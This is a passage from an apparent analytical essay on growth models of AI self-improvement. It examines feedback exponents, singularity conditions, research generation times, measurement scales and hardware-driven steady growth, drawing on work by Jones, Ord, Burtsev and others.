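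The proof in Jones's note reduces the pair to a single equation, which makes it possible to compare γ with the feedback exponent. Replace capital K with k = K^(1 − α), and ideas A with z = A^(1 − φ). Diminishing returns then drop out, leaving k to grow at a rate proportional to z^n and z at a rate proportional to k^m, where n is σ/(1 − φ), m is b/(1 − α), and n × m equals γ. Dividing one equation by the other shows that k^(m + 1) eventually rises in proportion to z^(n + 1). Substituting for k gives a power law in z alone, with an exponent of

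m(n + 1)/(m + 1)

This is above one exactly when mn is above one. With α, b and φ at one half, as in the earlier example, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises γ from 1 to 1.2. The exponent is then 1.1 for z, or 1.05 when converted back to ideas. As with hardware research, a loop strength that looks well above the threshold can give a feedback exponent only slightly above one.

Depreciation, the wear and tear on machines, does not change the threshold. It removes a fixed percentage of capital each year, but if γ is above one, the investment that ideas make possible eventually rises more than in proportion to capital. Depreciation therefore delays the explosion but does not prevent it, however high the rate.

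Cunningham and colleagues add money to their own model in a similar way. More capable AI earns more, and the earnings pay for computing power and data. One of these loops doesn't need better algorithms, because the money can buy larger training runs, which produce more capable models, which earn more money. Adding the economic loops to the condition requires five more elasticities, and there is little evidence on the most important one, the effect of AI's capabilities on output. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. The economic feedback could still operate within a single company, whose revenue can grow much faster than the economy. But it would be weak if AI became much better at optimising algorithms without becoming more useful to paying customers.

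### A reproduction number for research

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for improvements in AI, similar to the one used in epidemiology. In an epidemic, this is the number of people each infected person infects, and the epidemic grows if it is more than one. To calculate it for AI, Burtsev takes how much an improvement could raise the productivity of later research, multiplies it by the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next generation of models, and divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder.

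The threshold is again one, and in the simplest case it is the same threshold as before. Burtsev measures capability, x, on a logarithmic scale. Write g for the surviving gain and h for the rate at which progress gets harder. If both are constant and improvements feed back at once, x rises at a rate proportional to e^((g − h)x). Since x is a logarithm, the underlying level X = e^x follows

dX/dt = aX^(1 + g − h)

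The feedback exponent is 1 + g − h, which is above one when g/h is above one. All these thresholds equal one because each author divides the strength of the feedback by the force working against it, so the shared threshold is not evidence that real returns are close to one.

In Burtsev's model, a laboratory's 1% lead over its expected path shrinks in percentage terms when the reproduction number is below one and grows when it is above one. As with extra hardware in the simpler model, more money or more researchers speed everything up without changing whether the lead shrinks or grows. It is also hard to notice when the reproduction number crosses one. In one of Burtsev's simulations, it rises slightly above one and falls back before AI reaches human level, without anything resembling a takeoff. In another, it never reaches one, but feedback still brings human-level AI forward by almost three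 years and a much higher level by 22 years. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and says that no direct measurements of them exist.

The model also extends to several laboratories that learn from one another, where the largest eigenvalue again determines whether improvements grow or shrink from round to round. Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and each also gains 0.25% from a 1% improvement at either of the other two. A 1% improvement at all three then leads to a 1.1% improvement at each in the next round (0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25). In Burtsev's simulations, a group of this kind moves from human-level AI to the higher level faster than a group of secretive laboratories with stronger feedback loops of their own, even with 20% less effort.

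The ideas that pass between organisations are the spillovers that make Ho and Whitfill distrust their data. In the example, someone who measured only the loop inside one laboratory, however accurately, would find 0.6 and predict that progress will slow down.

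## Whether the result survives other equations, discrete steps and other scales

Forecasting from the last section's estimates requires assuming that AI research follows a power law, and nobody has shown that it does. Ord replaces the power law with more general equations, then asks what changes if improvement comes in discrete steps or if researchers measure it on a different scale.

### Growth without a power law

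Let the rate of progress be dA/dt = f(A), where A measures an AI system's ability or efficiency and f can be any function. The growth rate, f(A)/A, stays constant only if f(A) = kA for some constant k, so steady exponential growth still requires a linear equation. If f(A) eventually outgrows every multiple of A, the growth rate rises without limit.

In the power-law model, a growth rate that rises without limit always leads to a finite-time singularity. To see whether this holds in general, start with the time that a small gain takes. When A is rising at f(A) per year, a gain of dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

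t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, A passes every level before t*, and there is a singularity. Otherwise, A stays finite at all times. A singularity also requires f to stay positive, since growth stops at any level where f is zero. For f(A) = aA^p with A starting at 1, the integral is 1/((p − 1)a) when p is above one, which is the same singularity date as before, and infinite otherwise.

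Some functions of A grow faster than any multiple of A, yet the integral of their reciprocal is still infinite. Ord's main example is dA/dt = kA log A. If u is the natural logarithm of A, then du/dt is the growth rate of A, which is k log A, or ku. So u grows exponentially, and A is the exponential of an exponential. Its growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite at every time.

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) found the same behaviour in a slightly different equation, dx/dt = x(1 + log x). When he squared the factor in brackets, the singularity came back. The substitution u = log A explains why. If dA/dt = kA(log A)^q, then du/dt = ku^q, which is the original power law with log A in place of A. Growth accelerates for every positive q but reaches a singularity only if q is above one, so exponents above zero and up to one give acceleration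 with no singularity. Growth is still steady only at q = 0.

Ord gives an example from that range. Suppose A, some measure of AI, grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the power law, such rising growth rates would mean a coming singularity. But if the pattern continues, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. This growth corresponds to q = 1/2.

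The two kinds of acceleration can be very hard to tell apart. Both equations below start at A = 1 with growth of 10% a year, and in both, a 1% rise in A initially makes progress 1.1% faster.

| Years | dA/dt = 0.1A^1.1 | dA/dt = 0.1A(1 + 0.1 log A) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1,024 | 657 |
| 90 | 10 billion | 2.2 million |
| 100 | infinite | 29 million |

In the second equation, the effect of a 1% rise in A falls from 1.1% to 1.06% after 50 years and continues to fall towards 1%. Nobody could detect that change in the first two decades of real data. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because the integral depends on f at every level up to infinity. A measured exponent above one is still some evidence of an explosion, and it shows that growth was accelerating over the measured range. For most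 purposes, that acceleration matters more than whether a singularity follows, because no real process will reach the infinite levels at which the two equations differ in kind.

### How likely the in-between equations are

The usual knife-edge inference makes A log A look even less likely than an exponent of exactly one, because it sits between an exponent of one and every exponent above it. Ord replies that this argument depends mostly on the assumed functional form. Someone who is unsure of the form and gives A log A some chance of being right also gives the intermediate kind of growth it produces at least that chance.

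There is also a mechanism that would produce A log A. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each gets slightly more done when there are more colleagues to learn from, so that individual output is proportional to log A. Total output is then proportional to A log A. Ord later discovered that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had given the same justification in 2003. Kurzweil wanted an equation that avoided infinity, and he notes in *SingularityisNear Appendix* that any power above one leads to a singularity, even the "modest" square. That is a weak reason to reject those powers, since a model with a singularity can fit well until shortly before t*. The way researchers help one another is a better reason to use A log A.

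Ord concedes that the zone is still narrow, and that duplicated work or harder-to-find ideas could easily push growth out of it. Suppose ideas get slightly harder to find, so that dA/dt is proportional to A^0.95 log A. The growth rate is then proportional to log A/A^0.05, which eventually falls towards zero, but only after a very long acceleration that lasts until A reaches about 485 million.

A wider choice of functions gives no new reason to expect steady growth. The double exponential is no more robust as an exact path, because Growiec's 2010 theorem covers every pattern that a modeller fixes in advance. Ord's wider class of equations does change the usual argument, because it allows growth to accelerate without heading for a singularity, while under the power law accelerating growth always heads for one.

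### Improvement in cycles

All these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system helps to design a successor, developers train and test the successor, and only then can it start on the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term biologists use for populations. It could be seconds for a change to the software that feeds a model its instructions and tools, months for a new training run, or decades for a new way of printing chips.

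If every cycle takes the same time and raises A by f(A), there can be no singularity, however fast f grows. Only finitely many cycles fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. For example, if A starts at 1 and each cycle adds A², the next five values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. With time measured in cycles, the continuous equation dA/dt = A² gives an infinite A after one cycle, when the discrete version has only reached 2. A fixed delay in a continuous equation rules out a singularity in the same way.

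Steady exponential growth is still a knife-edge case when improvement happens in discrete cycles. The percentage gain in each cycle is f(A)/A, so if the cycles are equally long, growth is steady only if f is linear.

A singularity becomes possible again if the cycles get shorter fast enough, as in Solomonoff's model, where each generation of chips takes half as long as the last. Ord reports that Moravec later showed the speed-up need not be exponential. If the nth generation of machines takes 1/n² as long as the first, and the first takes two years, all the generations together take 3.3 years. If the nth generation takes 1/n as long, the times are two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, and the total grows without limit.

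Ord turns this into a theorem with two conditions. There is a singularity if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in A add up to infinity.

The generation times have to shrink quickly, but the gains can stay the same or even get smaller, as long as their sum is unlimited. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other, as Ord shows with two extreme examples. In the table, the first cycle takes one month and A starts at 1.

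| Time for the nth cycle | What the nth cycle does | A after four cycles (about two months) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n months | multiplies A by 2^A | a number with 620 digits | never |
| 1/n^1.01 months | adds 1/n to A | 3.1 | after about 101 months |

He takes this as a sign that falling generation times drive singular growth. That is right about whether growth reaches infinity in finite time, but the table also shows that a process can have a singularity and still grow slowly for a long time. Halfway to its singularity, after 50 months, the process in the bottom row has gone through more than 10^29 cycles and A has reached only about 70. By then each cycle takes far less time than light needs to cross an atom. No physical process could follow that path, whereas the process without a singularity would have passed any practical limit within its first three months.

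### When cycles can't get any shorter

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. Some improvement loops are already extremely short, but each improves only a small part of the system. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions will soon stop improving unless the underlying model changes too.

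Suppose each cycle raises A by 20%, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With no lower limit on cycle length, infinitely many cycles fit into ten years. Now suppose no cycle can take less than a month. The cycles reach that floor after about nine years, when A is about 80 times its starting level. From then on there are twelve cycles a year, and A grows steadily, by a factor of about 8.9 a year.

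So a process that was heading for a singularity has settled into exponential growth without anyone tuning an exponent. Ord finds this outcome quite plausible. But the example contains an exact assumption, which we can see by working out the feedback exponent.

Let the percentage gain per cycle vary as A^q, and let the time per cycle vary as A^(−m). The growth rate is approximately the gain divided by the time, so it varies as A^(q + m), and

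p = 1 + q + m

In the example, the gain is always 20%, so q is zero. Each gain shortens the cycle by 10%, which makes m about 0.58 and p about 1.58. Once the cycles reach the floor, m falls to zero and p falls to one. The value of p is then exactly one only because q is exactly zero.

The assumption of linearity is now an assumption that the percentage gain per cycle stays constant. If q were 0.1, the gain per cycle would double, from 20% to 40%, over the next thousandfold rise in A. If q were −0.1, it would halve. Jones's doubling test applies here too, because a constant 20% gain means that a system with twice the level of A adds twice as much to A in each cycle. Ord doesn't argue that it would. He calls the constant gain an assumption, says that other functions are possible, and notes that a fixed absolute gain per cycle would make A grow linearly.

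A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity, but it doesn't by itself make growth steady. Growth would become steady if the percentage gain per cycle also had an upper limit, because feedback of any strength above the threshold would then push the growth rate towards a maximum and keep it there. That limit needs a justification separate from the reasons for thinking that cycles take time.

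### Chess on two scales

AI capability has no agreed unit, unlike economic output, which can be measured in dollars. The same progress can therefore look exponential on one scale and steady or slowing on another.

The Elo ratings of the best chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, at about 50 points a year. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Leaving draws aside, every 400 points of advantage multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so 50 points multiply them by 1.33. As Ord points out, we could therefore equally well describe computer chess as improving exponentially, with the odds of beating a fixed opponent growing by 33% a year. The feedback exponent that fits this record is zero if we measure progress in Elo points and one if we measure it in odds.

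In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton University's centre for technology policy (CITP), the computer scientist Ed Felten accepts that such a conversion is always possible but still considers Elo the natural scale for chess. Chess officials chose it to rate human players, not to make a point about AI, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. One commenter replied that games only rank players, so any number attached to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten answered that this might be true of chess, but that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a system gets wrong.

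An error rate has the same problem. Suppose a system gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and that figure falls by one percentage point a year, reaching zero after ten years. The decline is a straight line, but engineers often prefer to measure how long a system runs between failures. The average run grows from 10 tasks to 100 after nine years, reaches 1,000 shortly before year ten, and becomes infinite at year ten. If M is the number of tasks per error, dM/dt is proportional to M², which is a power law with p = 2 and a genuine singularity. Ord uses a case of this kind to show that a quantity can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening, because the system has simply become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

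The choice of scale also undermines an argument Felten made in an earlier post. Chess programs gained rating points at a constant pace while their computing power grew exponentially. He argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, a designer's performance rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, I. He set dI/dt proportional to log I, which makes intelligence grow like t log t, barely faster than linearly. But that equation assumes that the designer's performance determines the amount of intelligence added each year. If it determines the percentage added, the equation is dI/dt = I log I, and the growth is doubly exponential. Logarithmic returns are compatible with either assumption, so the chess record doesn't show which is right.

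### One trend, two graphs

Two popular graphs of AI progress differ in the same way. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark-based scale that Cunningham and colleagues used, progress looks like a fairly straight line. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. This has grown exponentially or faster. Gregory Lewis argues in the 2026 essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* that the two graphs are essentially the same, with different vertical axes. On METR's own set of tasks, the time horizon doubles with about each additional 6% of the total score, so when scores rise in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially.

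Lewis thinks neither axis measures capability itself. Updating Anthropic's Claude Opus from version 4.5 to 4.6 raised its time horizon from 293 minutes to 719. If time horizons measured capability, that single update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. The even spacing of the Epoch index is no more secure, because it depends on the curve Epoch assumes between a model's capability and its score, and on that curve having the same shape for every benchmark. Without the assumption of a shared shape, the scores show which models are better but not by how much.

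### What rescaling does to the exponent

Suppose two researchers study the same technology, and one of them uses A while the other uses B = A^k, where k is positive. If A follows dA/dt = aA^p, then by the chain rule

dB/dt = kA^(k − 1) · aA^p = kaA^(k + p − 1)

Since A = B^(1/k), this becomes

dB/dt = kaB^(1 + (p − 1)/k)

If A's exponent is p, B's is 1 + (p − 1)/k. B's exponent is above, equal to or below one whenever A's is, so the two researchers agree on whether growth is speeding up, holding steady or slowing down. They also agree on the date of any singularity, but not on how far the exponent is from one. An exponent of 1.2 for A becomes 1.1 for B if k is 2, and 3 if k is 0.1.

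A statement that the exponent is close to one is therefore meaningless unless the scale is specified. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions gave an exponent of 1.05 for the efficiency of AI software. On a scale with k = 0.1, the same assumptions give 1.5, which sounds far more explosive but describes the same forecast. A thousandfold gain in A is a twofold gain in B, and the growth rate rises by about 40% over that stretch on either scale.

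It therefore seems better to state such claims in terms of the factor by which the growth rate changes between today's technology and its limits. That factor is R^(p − 1), where R is the total gain available, and it is the same for A and B. The set of futures with roughly steady growth calculated earlier, in which the growth rate stays within a factor of two, is also the same on both scales, although the range of exponents that describes it changes width.

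The probability that someone gives to that narrow range of exponents can still depend on the scale. The even spread of exponents from 0 to 2 considered earlier gave it a 10% chance over a thousandfold gain. Applying the same even spread to the exponent for A² would give a 5% chance, for the same technology and the same outcome. An even spread of probability is therefore not neutral, because it depends on the choice of scale.

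Taking the logarithm of A changes the result more than raising A to a power does. If A grows exponentially, log A grows linearly and its percentage growth rate falls, so whether growth counts as steady depends on whether we measure A or log A.

| Growth of A | Growth of log A |
|---|---|
| straight line | ever slower, like log t |
| exponential | straight line |
| doubly exponential | exponential |
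| singularity at t* | singularity at t* |

The bottom row is the exception because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If two measures are similar, either both reach a singularity at the same time or neither does. Tasks per error and percentage correct are not similar, because a percentage can't exceed 100.

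An early model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) uses both scales. Moravec assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies the speed of computers, V, so that V = e^W. While a constant number of people do the research, knowledge grows linearly and computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's Law. Once computers do the research at a rate proportional to their speed, dW/dt = e^W, or equivalently dV/dt = V², and both quantities become infinite at the same moment. Whether progress was exponential before the computers took over depends on whether it is measured by knowledge or by computer speed.

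The efficiency models allow less choice of scale because they assume L = CA, so doubling efficiency must double the research work done by the same chips. The formula p = 1 + λ − β holds only on that scale. If efficiency measured this way grows at a constant percentage rate, the Epoch index rises linearly, by about 4.5 points per doubling at the rate Cunningham and colleagues used.

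## Steady growth driven by an input from outside the loop

In the efficiency model, Ord holds the stock of computing hardware, C, constant, assuming it will grow much more slowly than AI efficiency. That is reasonable if efficiency growth is accelerating. But if efficiency growth is slowing, it will eventually be no faster than hardware growth, and new chips will matter increasingly. Jones's population model has the same structure, because the number of researchers grows for reasons unrelated to the research.

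### Why growth settles

In the idea production function, the growth rate of ideas is

g = δL^λ A^(φ − 1)

Suppose the number of researchers, L, grows at a constant rate n. Each year the extra researchers raise g by a proportion λn, and the larger stock of ideas changes it by a proportion (φ − 1)g. Adding the two gives

dg/dt = g[λn − (1 − φ)g]

Girardi's lecture slides, *Advanced Macroeconomics*, use this equation to sort the possible outcomes by the value of φ. When φ is below one, the bracket is positive if g is below Jones's steady rate of λn/(1 − φ) and negative if g is above it, so g moves towards that rate.

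In the earlier example, with λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and 1% more researchers each year, growth settles at 2% a year. If ideas are growing at 4%, the increasing difficulty of discovery lowers g by 2% of its value each year and the extra researchers raise it by only 1%, so growth slows. If ideas are growing at 1%, the difficulty lowers g by only 0.5% of its value each year, so growth speeds up. If φ is 0.6 instead, growth settles at about 2.5%, so an error in φ changes the long-run growth rate but doesn't prevent growth from settling.

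A φ of exactly one was the only value that gave steady growth with a fixed number of researchers. With a growing number, as Jones points out, the growth rate itself keeps growing, and in the example it would double every 69 years. If φ is above one, both terms increase g and the model has a singularity.

*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) finds the same reversal in a model where knowledge and physical capital support each other. When the feedback is exactly strong enough for the two to sustain steady growth unaided, steady growth is possible only if the population stays constant. When the feedback is weaker, population growth sets the long-run rate, and other changes affect growth only temporarily. In the paper's simulations, doubling research productivity initially adds as much as 2.7 percentage points to knowledge growth, but nothing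 in the long run. Raising population growth from 2% to 3% a year adds 0.64 points permanently.

The growth rate can take a very long time to settle. Once it is close to its long-run value, the gap between the two shrinks at a rate of λn. If λ = 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, the gap takes about 69 years to halve. An economy whose growth rate started at 4% and was falling toward 2% would still be growing at 2.9% after 50 years and 2.5% after 100.

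### Overshooting the steady path

The equation for g rules out overshooting, because g changes more and more slowly as it approaches the settling point. Models with more variables allow overshooting. Arnold (2006), in *The Dynamics of the Jones R&D Growth Model*, studied Jones's full 1995 model, which also includes capital and firms that do research for profit. With λ = 1, exactly one path leads to steady growth, and the economy may approach steady growth smoothly or with oscillations.

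In the model of Le Van and colleagues, the oscillations can go on forever. Time moves in yearly steps, and some knowledge becomes obsolete each year. They prove that the economy converges to its steady path from any starting point if existing knowledge does not on balance hinder discovery and returns diminish strongly enough. They then consider a strongly negative φ, which means that a larger stock of knowledge makes discovery much harder. In their main example, where half of all knowledge becomes obsolete each year and the population grows by 10% a year, the steady path becomes unstable when φ falls below about −2.96.

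At φ = −3.5, their equation gives a two-year cycle. If knowledge starts 33% above its steady path, obsolescence reduces it to 66% of the next year's steady level. Discovery has become so hard that researchers add only 19%, which leaves knowledge 15% below the path. Discovery is then much easier. The following year, the surviving knowledge equals 42% of that year's steady level and researchers add 91%, so knowledge is again 33% above the path. They prove that cycles of every length exist when φ is below about −6.64.

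Le Van and colleagues describe these examples as a stress test of the theory, which is accurate because the path becomes unstable only at extreme values. An estimate they cite for the United States implies a φ of about −2, at which the path is stable even if half of all knowledge is lost each year. If only 2% is lost each year, φ would have to be below about −97 to make the path unstable. For AI software, the β of one that Davidson and colleagues use corresponds to a φ of zero. Even in a cycle, knowledge grows at the steady rate on average, because each full cycle returns it to the same position relative to a growing path.

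### The exact condition moves to the input

As Growiec notes, the linear equation is now in the labour force, where Jones defends it and Solow doubts it.

An error there can take far longer to matter, because an equation that is slightly off linear departs from steady exponential growth only as its own variable grows. Suppose the feedback exponent for population is 0.9 instead of 1. The population growth rate then halves by the time population has grown roughly a thousandfold, which takes 1,000 years if growth starts at 1% a year. During that time, the growth rate of ideas falls slowly along with the growth rate of researchers. A model with this flaw could describe several centuries of nearly steady growth.

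The input may also respond to events inside the loop. In Jones's example, a research subsidy leads people to do more research and have fewer children. This speeds up discovery at first, but it lowers population growth and therefore the long-run growth of ideas.

### Hardware that grows at its own rate

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that hardware grows at a constant rate c, whatever happens to efficiency. The growth rate of efficiency is

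g = δC^λ A^(λ − β)

and the same steps as before give

dg/dt = g[λc − (β − λ)g]

If λ is below β, the growth rate settles at λc/(β − λ). If λ equals β, the growth rate rises exponentially, and if λ is above β, there is a singularity. The boundary is still λ = β, as in the model with fixed hardware, but below it growth now approaches a steady rate instead of fading towards zero.

Adding up successive rounds of improvement gives the same steady rate. If r is the returns ratio λ/β, 1% more hardware supplies 1% more AI labour, which eventually makes software r% more efficient. That adds another r% to AI labour, which improves efficiency by a further r²%, and so on. The total gain in efficiency is r + r² + r³ + ..., or r/(1 − r) per cent. Efficiency therefore grows as fast as hardware if r is 0.5, and nine times as fast if r is 0.9.

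The table shows what this means if β is one and AI takes over all the research when hardware and efficiency are each tripling every year.

| λ | Steady growth rate of efficiency | Efficiency then multiplies each year by | Gain in efficiency before growth is within 10% of the steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | c/3 | 1.4 | 54 times |
| 0.5 | c | 3 | none needed |
| 0.75 | 3c | 27 | about 2,000 times |
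| 0.9 | 9c | about 20,000 | about 3 billion times |
| 1 | none; the rate keeps rising | – | – |

Steady growth therefore no longer requires one exact value of λ, only a value below β. But if λ is close to β, the steady rate may matter little in practice. At λ = 0.9, growth would take a little over four years to approach its steady rate, and efficiency would by then have improved by a factor of about three billion. If the technology reached its limits before then, observers would see only the acceleration that precedes the steady phase.

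Ho and Whitfill's figures for language models, a returns ratio of 0.96 with labour making up a third of research input, give a milder result. If AI replaced all the human researchers and hardware kept growing 3.7-fold a year (a continuous rate of 1.3), the steady rate would satisfy

g = 0.96 × (1.3 + 0.33g)

The solution is about 1.8, so efficiency, which had been improving threefold a year, would end up improving about sixfold a year. With hardware held fixed, the same figures imply that growth fades. Much of the disagreement between those two forecasts is therefore about hardware. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions are just past the boundary, so growth would accelerate even without hardware growth, for as long as returns stayed at that level.

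### Why hardware should grow exponentially, and for how long

Jones's argument for a linear population equation does not carry over to hardware. Computer chips do not make more chips, so doubling the number in use does not by itself double next year's production. It might if a company with twice the hardware earned twice the revenue and spent a fixed share of it on new chips. But then hardware growth would depend on how useful the AI was, so it would no longer come from outside the loop.

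Any departure from a linear equation would also show up much sooner for hardware than for population. With a feedback exponent of 0.9, the growth rate again halves by the time the quantity has grown about a thousandfold, which takes about nine years for hardware that starts out tripling every year.

A quantity that cannot grow forever can still support steady growth for a time, as rising education and research did in the United States. Jones compares this to an economy whose investment rate keeps rising. Such an economy can grow at a constant rate above its long-run rate until investment approaches 100% of output.

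Spending on AI hardware has the same ceiling. A budget that started at 1% of world output and tripled every year would exceed all of it in a little over four years, unless output also grew very fast. Progress in chip design could keep computing power rising after spending levelled off, but chip makers have needed more research for each doubling than for the one before.

The supply of human researchers has a slower version of this problem. In a report on whether AI could cause explosive growth, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy predicts that the number of researchers will grow more slowly as population growth declines this century. In models like Jones's, income per person then grows more slowly too, and Open Philanthropy considers stagnation highly plausible. Jones is less sure about the timing, because researchers are still a small share of the workforce and many more people could join them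 as China and India develop.

Better education might replace population as the growing input. Groth (2015), in *Knowledge creation and human capital in a growing economy*, observes that average schooling has recently risen by about 0.8 years per decade in the European Union and 0.7 in the United States, and that longer lives give people a reason to study for longer. If every additional year of school raised a researcher's skill by 10%, then 0.8 years per decade would add about 0.8% a year to research input. This could continue as long as schooling kept lengthening at that pace. But if skill rises as a power of years in school, for which Groth finds some empirical support, each extra year adds a smaller percentage and the contribution fades. Steady growth therefore again depends on an exact condition, here that each extra year of school raises skill by the same percentage.

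If the outside input stops growing, the growth rate fades, as it does with any fixed number of researchers. Once an economy has settled at its steady rate, its growth rate halves 1/(λn) years after the number of researchers stops rising. That is 100 years if λ = 1 and the number of researchers had been rising by 1% a year. For automated research the time is 1/(λc), which is less than two years if λ = 0.5 and hardware had been tripling every year. Steady growth in AI would therefore depend far more closely on continued growth in hardware than economic growth depends on population growth.

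### When AI helps to supply the hardware

AI systems may also earn the money for new chips or help to design them. Suppose hardware still grows at the rate c for outside reasons, and each 1% gain in AI efficiency brings in a further m% of hardware. Efficiency then settles at

g = λc/(β − λ(1 + m))

provided that λ(1 + m) is below β. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the steady rate is c if m is zero, 2c if m is 0.5, and 5c if m is 0.8. When m reaches one, growth no longer settles, and above one there is a singularity.

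Growth can therefore stay steady with some feedback from AI to hardware, although the feedback makes growth faster and narrows the range of parameters that allow it to be steady. But this range exists only if some hardware growth comes from outside the loop. If every addition to the hardware depends on better AI, c is zero, and the formula gives a growth rate of zero for any m below the boundary. Growth then fades below the boundary, accelerates above it, and is again steady only if λ(1 + m) equals β exactly.

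## Steady growth maintained by product variety, bottlenecks or returns that level off

In a 1956 paper, Solow criticised the Harrod–Domar model and offered a way off the knife-edge. In that model, capital grows at the rate s/v, where s is the share of output that people save and invest, and v is capital per unit of output. If people save 12% of output and v is 3, capital grows at 4% a year. If the labour force grows at only 3%, the number of machines grows faster than the number of workers available to run them, and because v is constant, nothing corrects the mismatch.

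Solow let v change. Firms with plentiful capital give each worker more of it, each extra machine adds less output than the last, and v rises. Suppose output is proportional to K^α, as in the Cobb–Douglas form, and leave aside depreciation and technical progress. Then

dv/dt = (1 − α)(s − nv)

where n is the growth rate of the labour force. So v moves towards s/n, which is 4 in this example, and at that point capital and labour both grow at 3%. If people save 15% instead, v settles at 5. The savings ratio no longer has to match anything exactly, because v adjusts to it. With α at one third, half of the gap closes in about 35 years.

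In Solow's model, the labour force still grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model, so the model keeps a linear equation of the kind discussed in the last section. Later economists looked for a similar adjustment inside the growth process that could keep growth steady without an outside input.

### Linear only in the limit

Solow's adjustment works because the output from an extra machine can fall as far as necessary. In 1990 Larry Jones (not the Jones of the linearity critique) and Rodolfo Manuelli showed that growth can continue indefinitely if that output stays above a high enough floor. Suppose an extra machine always adds at least a third of its cost to yearly output. An economy that invests 12% of its output then keeps its capital growing by at least 4% a year, even with a constant labour force.

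Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, apply the argument to ideas. They allow the growth rate of ideas to depend on the stock of ideas in almost any way, so long as the growth rate approaches a positive constant as the stock becomes large. Before it nears that constant, growth can slow down, speed up or alternate between the two.

In their main example, knowledge and researchers can partly replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily. With a constant number of researchers, L, the growth rate of ideas is

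g = [a^r + (cL/A)^r]^(1/r), where r = (ε − 1)/ε

and a and c are constants. The table compares two cases that both start with 8% growth.

| Stock of ideas, A | Growth rate if ε = 2 | Growth rate if ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 2.04% | 0.0016% |

When the elasticity ε is above one, accumulated knowledge can keep discovery going almost unaided, and growth levels off at 2%. When ε is below one, the fixed team becomes a bottleneck, and growth fades unless the team expands. Jones's idea production function corresponds to an ε of exactly one. Dalgaard and Kreiner point out that there is no particular reason to expect that value either, and they doubt that anyone could measure the elasticity.

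They also ask why a new piece of information should be completely useless for discovery just because people already know a great deal. But steady growth requires more than new ideas being somewhat useful. With φ = 0.9, each new idea helps with later discoveries, but by less than the one before, and growth still fades.

The example also assumes that doubling both knowledge and researchers exactly doubles the number of discoveries. If it multiplied discoveries by 2^0.9 instead, then at high levels of knowledge the growth rate would fall in proportion to A^(−0.1), halving with every thousandfold rise in A. The equation still has to become linear eventually, even if it isn't linear at any level of knowledge observed so far.

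### More researchers, more products

Jones's strongest evidence against φ = 1 was that the number of researchers rose more than eightfold while growth did not speed up. A second group of models keeps φ = 1 for each product and explains this evidence by dilution. As the economist Philip Trammell sets out in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, innovators need a monopoly to recover their costs, so a larger population develops more products instead of assigning more researchers to each.

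If L researchers are spread across N products, the efficiency of making each product grows at a rate that depends on L/N, the number of researchers per product. When N rises in proportion to L, that ratio stays constant, and so does the growth rate. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (2025) cites American evidence of this pattern: the number of firms rises with population, while the number of research workers per firm stays stable.

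The second exact condition that Jones identified in 1999 is that N must grow in proportion to L. If N rose only as the 0.9th power of L, the number of researchers per product would double each time L grew about a thousandfold. That takes roughly 700 years if L grows at 1% a year, but a little over six years if L consists of AI researchers whose number triples every year.

In *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, growth stays steady only if the cost of creating a product keeps pace with the profit from selling it. If the cost rose faster, fewer firms would enter, population growth would add more and more developers to each product, and growth would become explosive. In that model, a cost that is constant in hours of labour meets this condition.

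Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of constant returns within each product. In their model, firms find further improvements harder and harder to make, eventually run out of ideas and leave the market. New firms replace them with technologies that still have room for improvement, and this turnover keeps overall growth steady. Trammell notes that this fits evidence that individual products need ever more research to keep improving at the same rate. Growth averages 2% a year if each technology allows a fivefold improvement over 80 years, but it slows if each new technology has less room for improvement than the last.

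### Firms that enter and leave

Peretto (2018), in *Robust endogenous growth*, claims that steady growth occurs for a "thick set of parameter values" rather than at a single exact value. In his model, production can rise more than proportionally with the knowledge that drives growth, and the economy still returns to its steady path. Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, extend the claim to increasing, constant or decreasing returns. When knowledge makes firms more profitable, new firms enter and take market share, which cancels the extra incentive to innovate.

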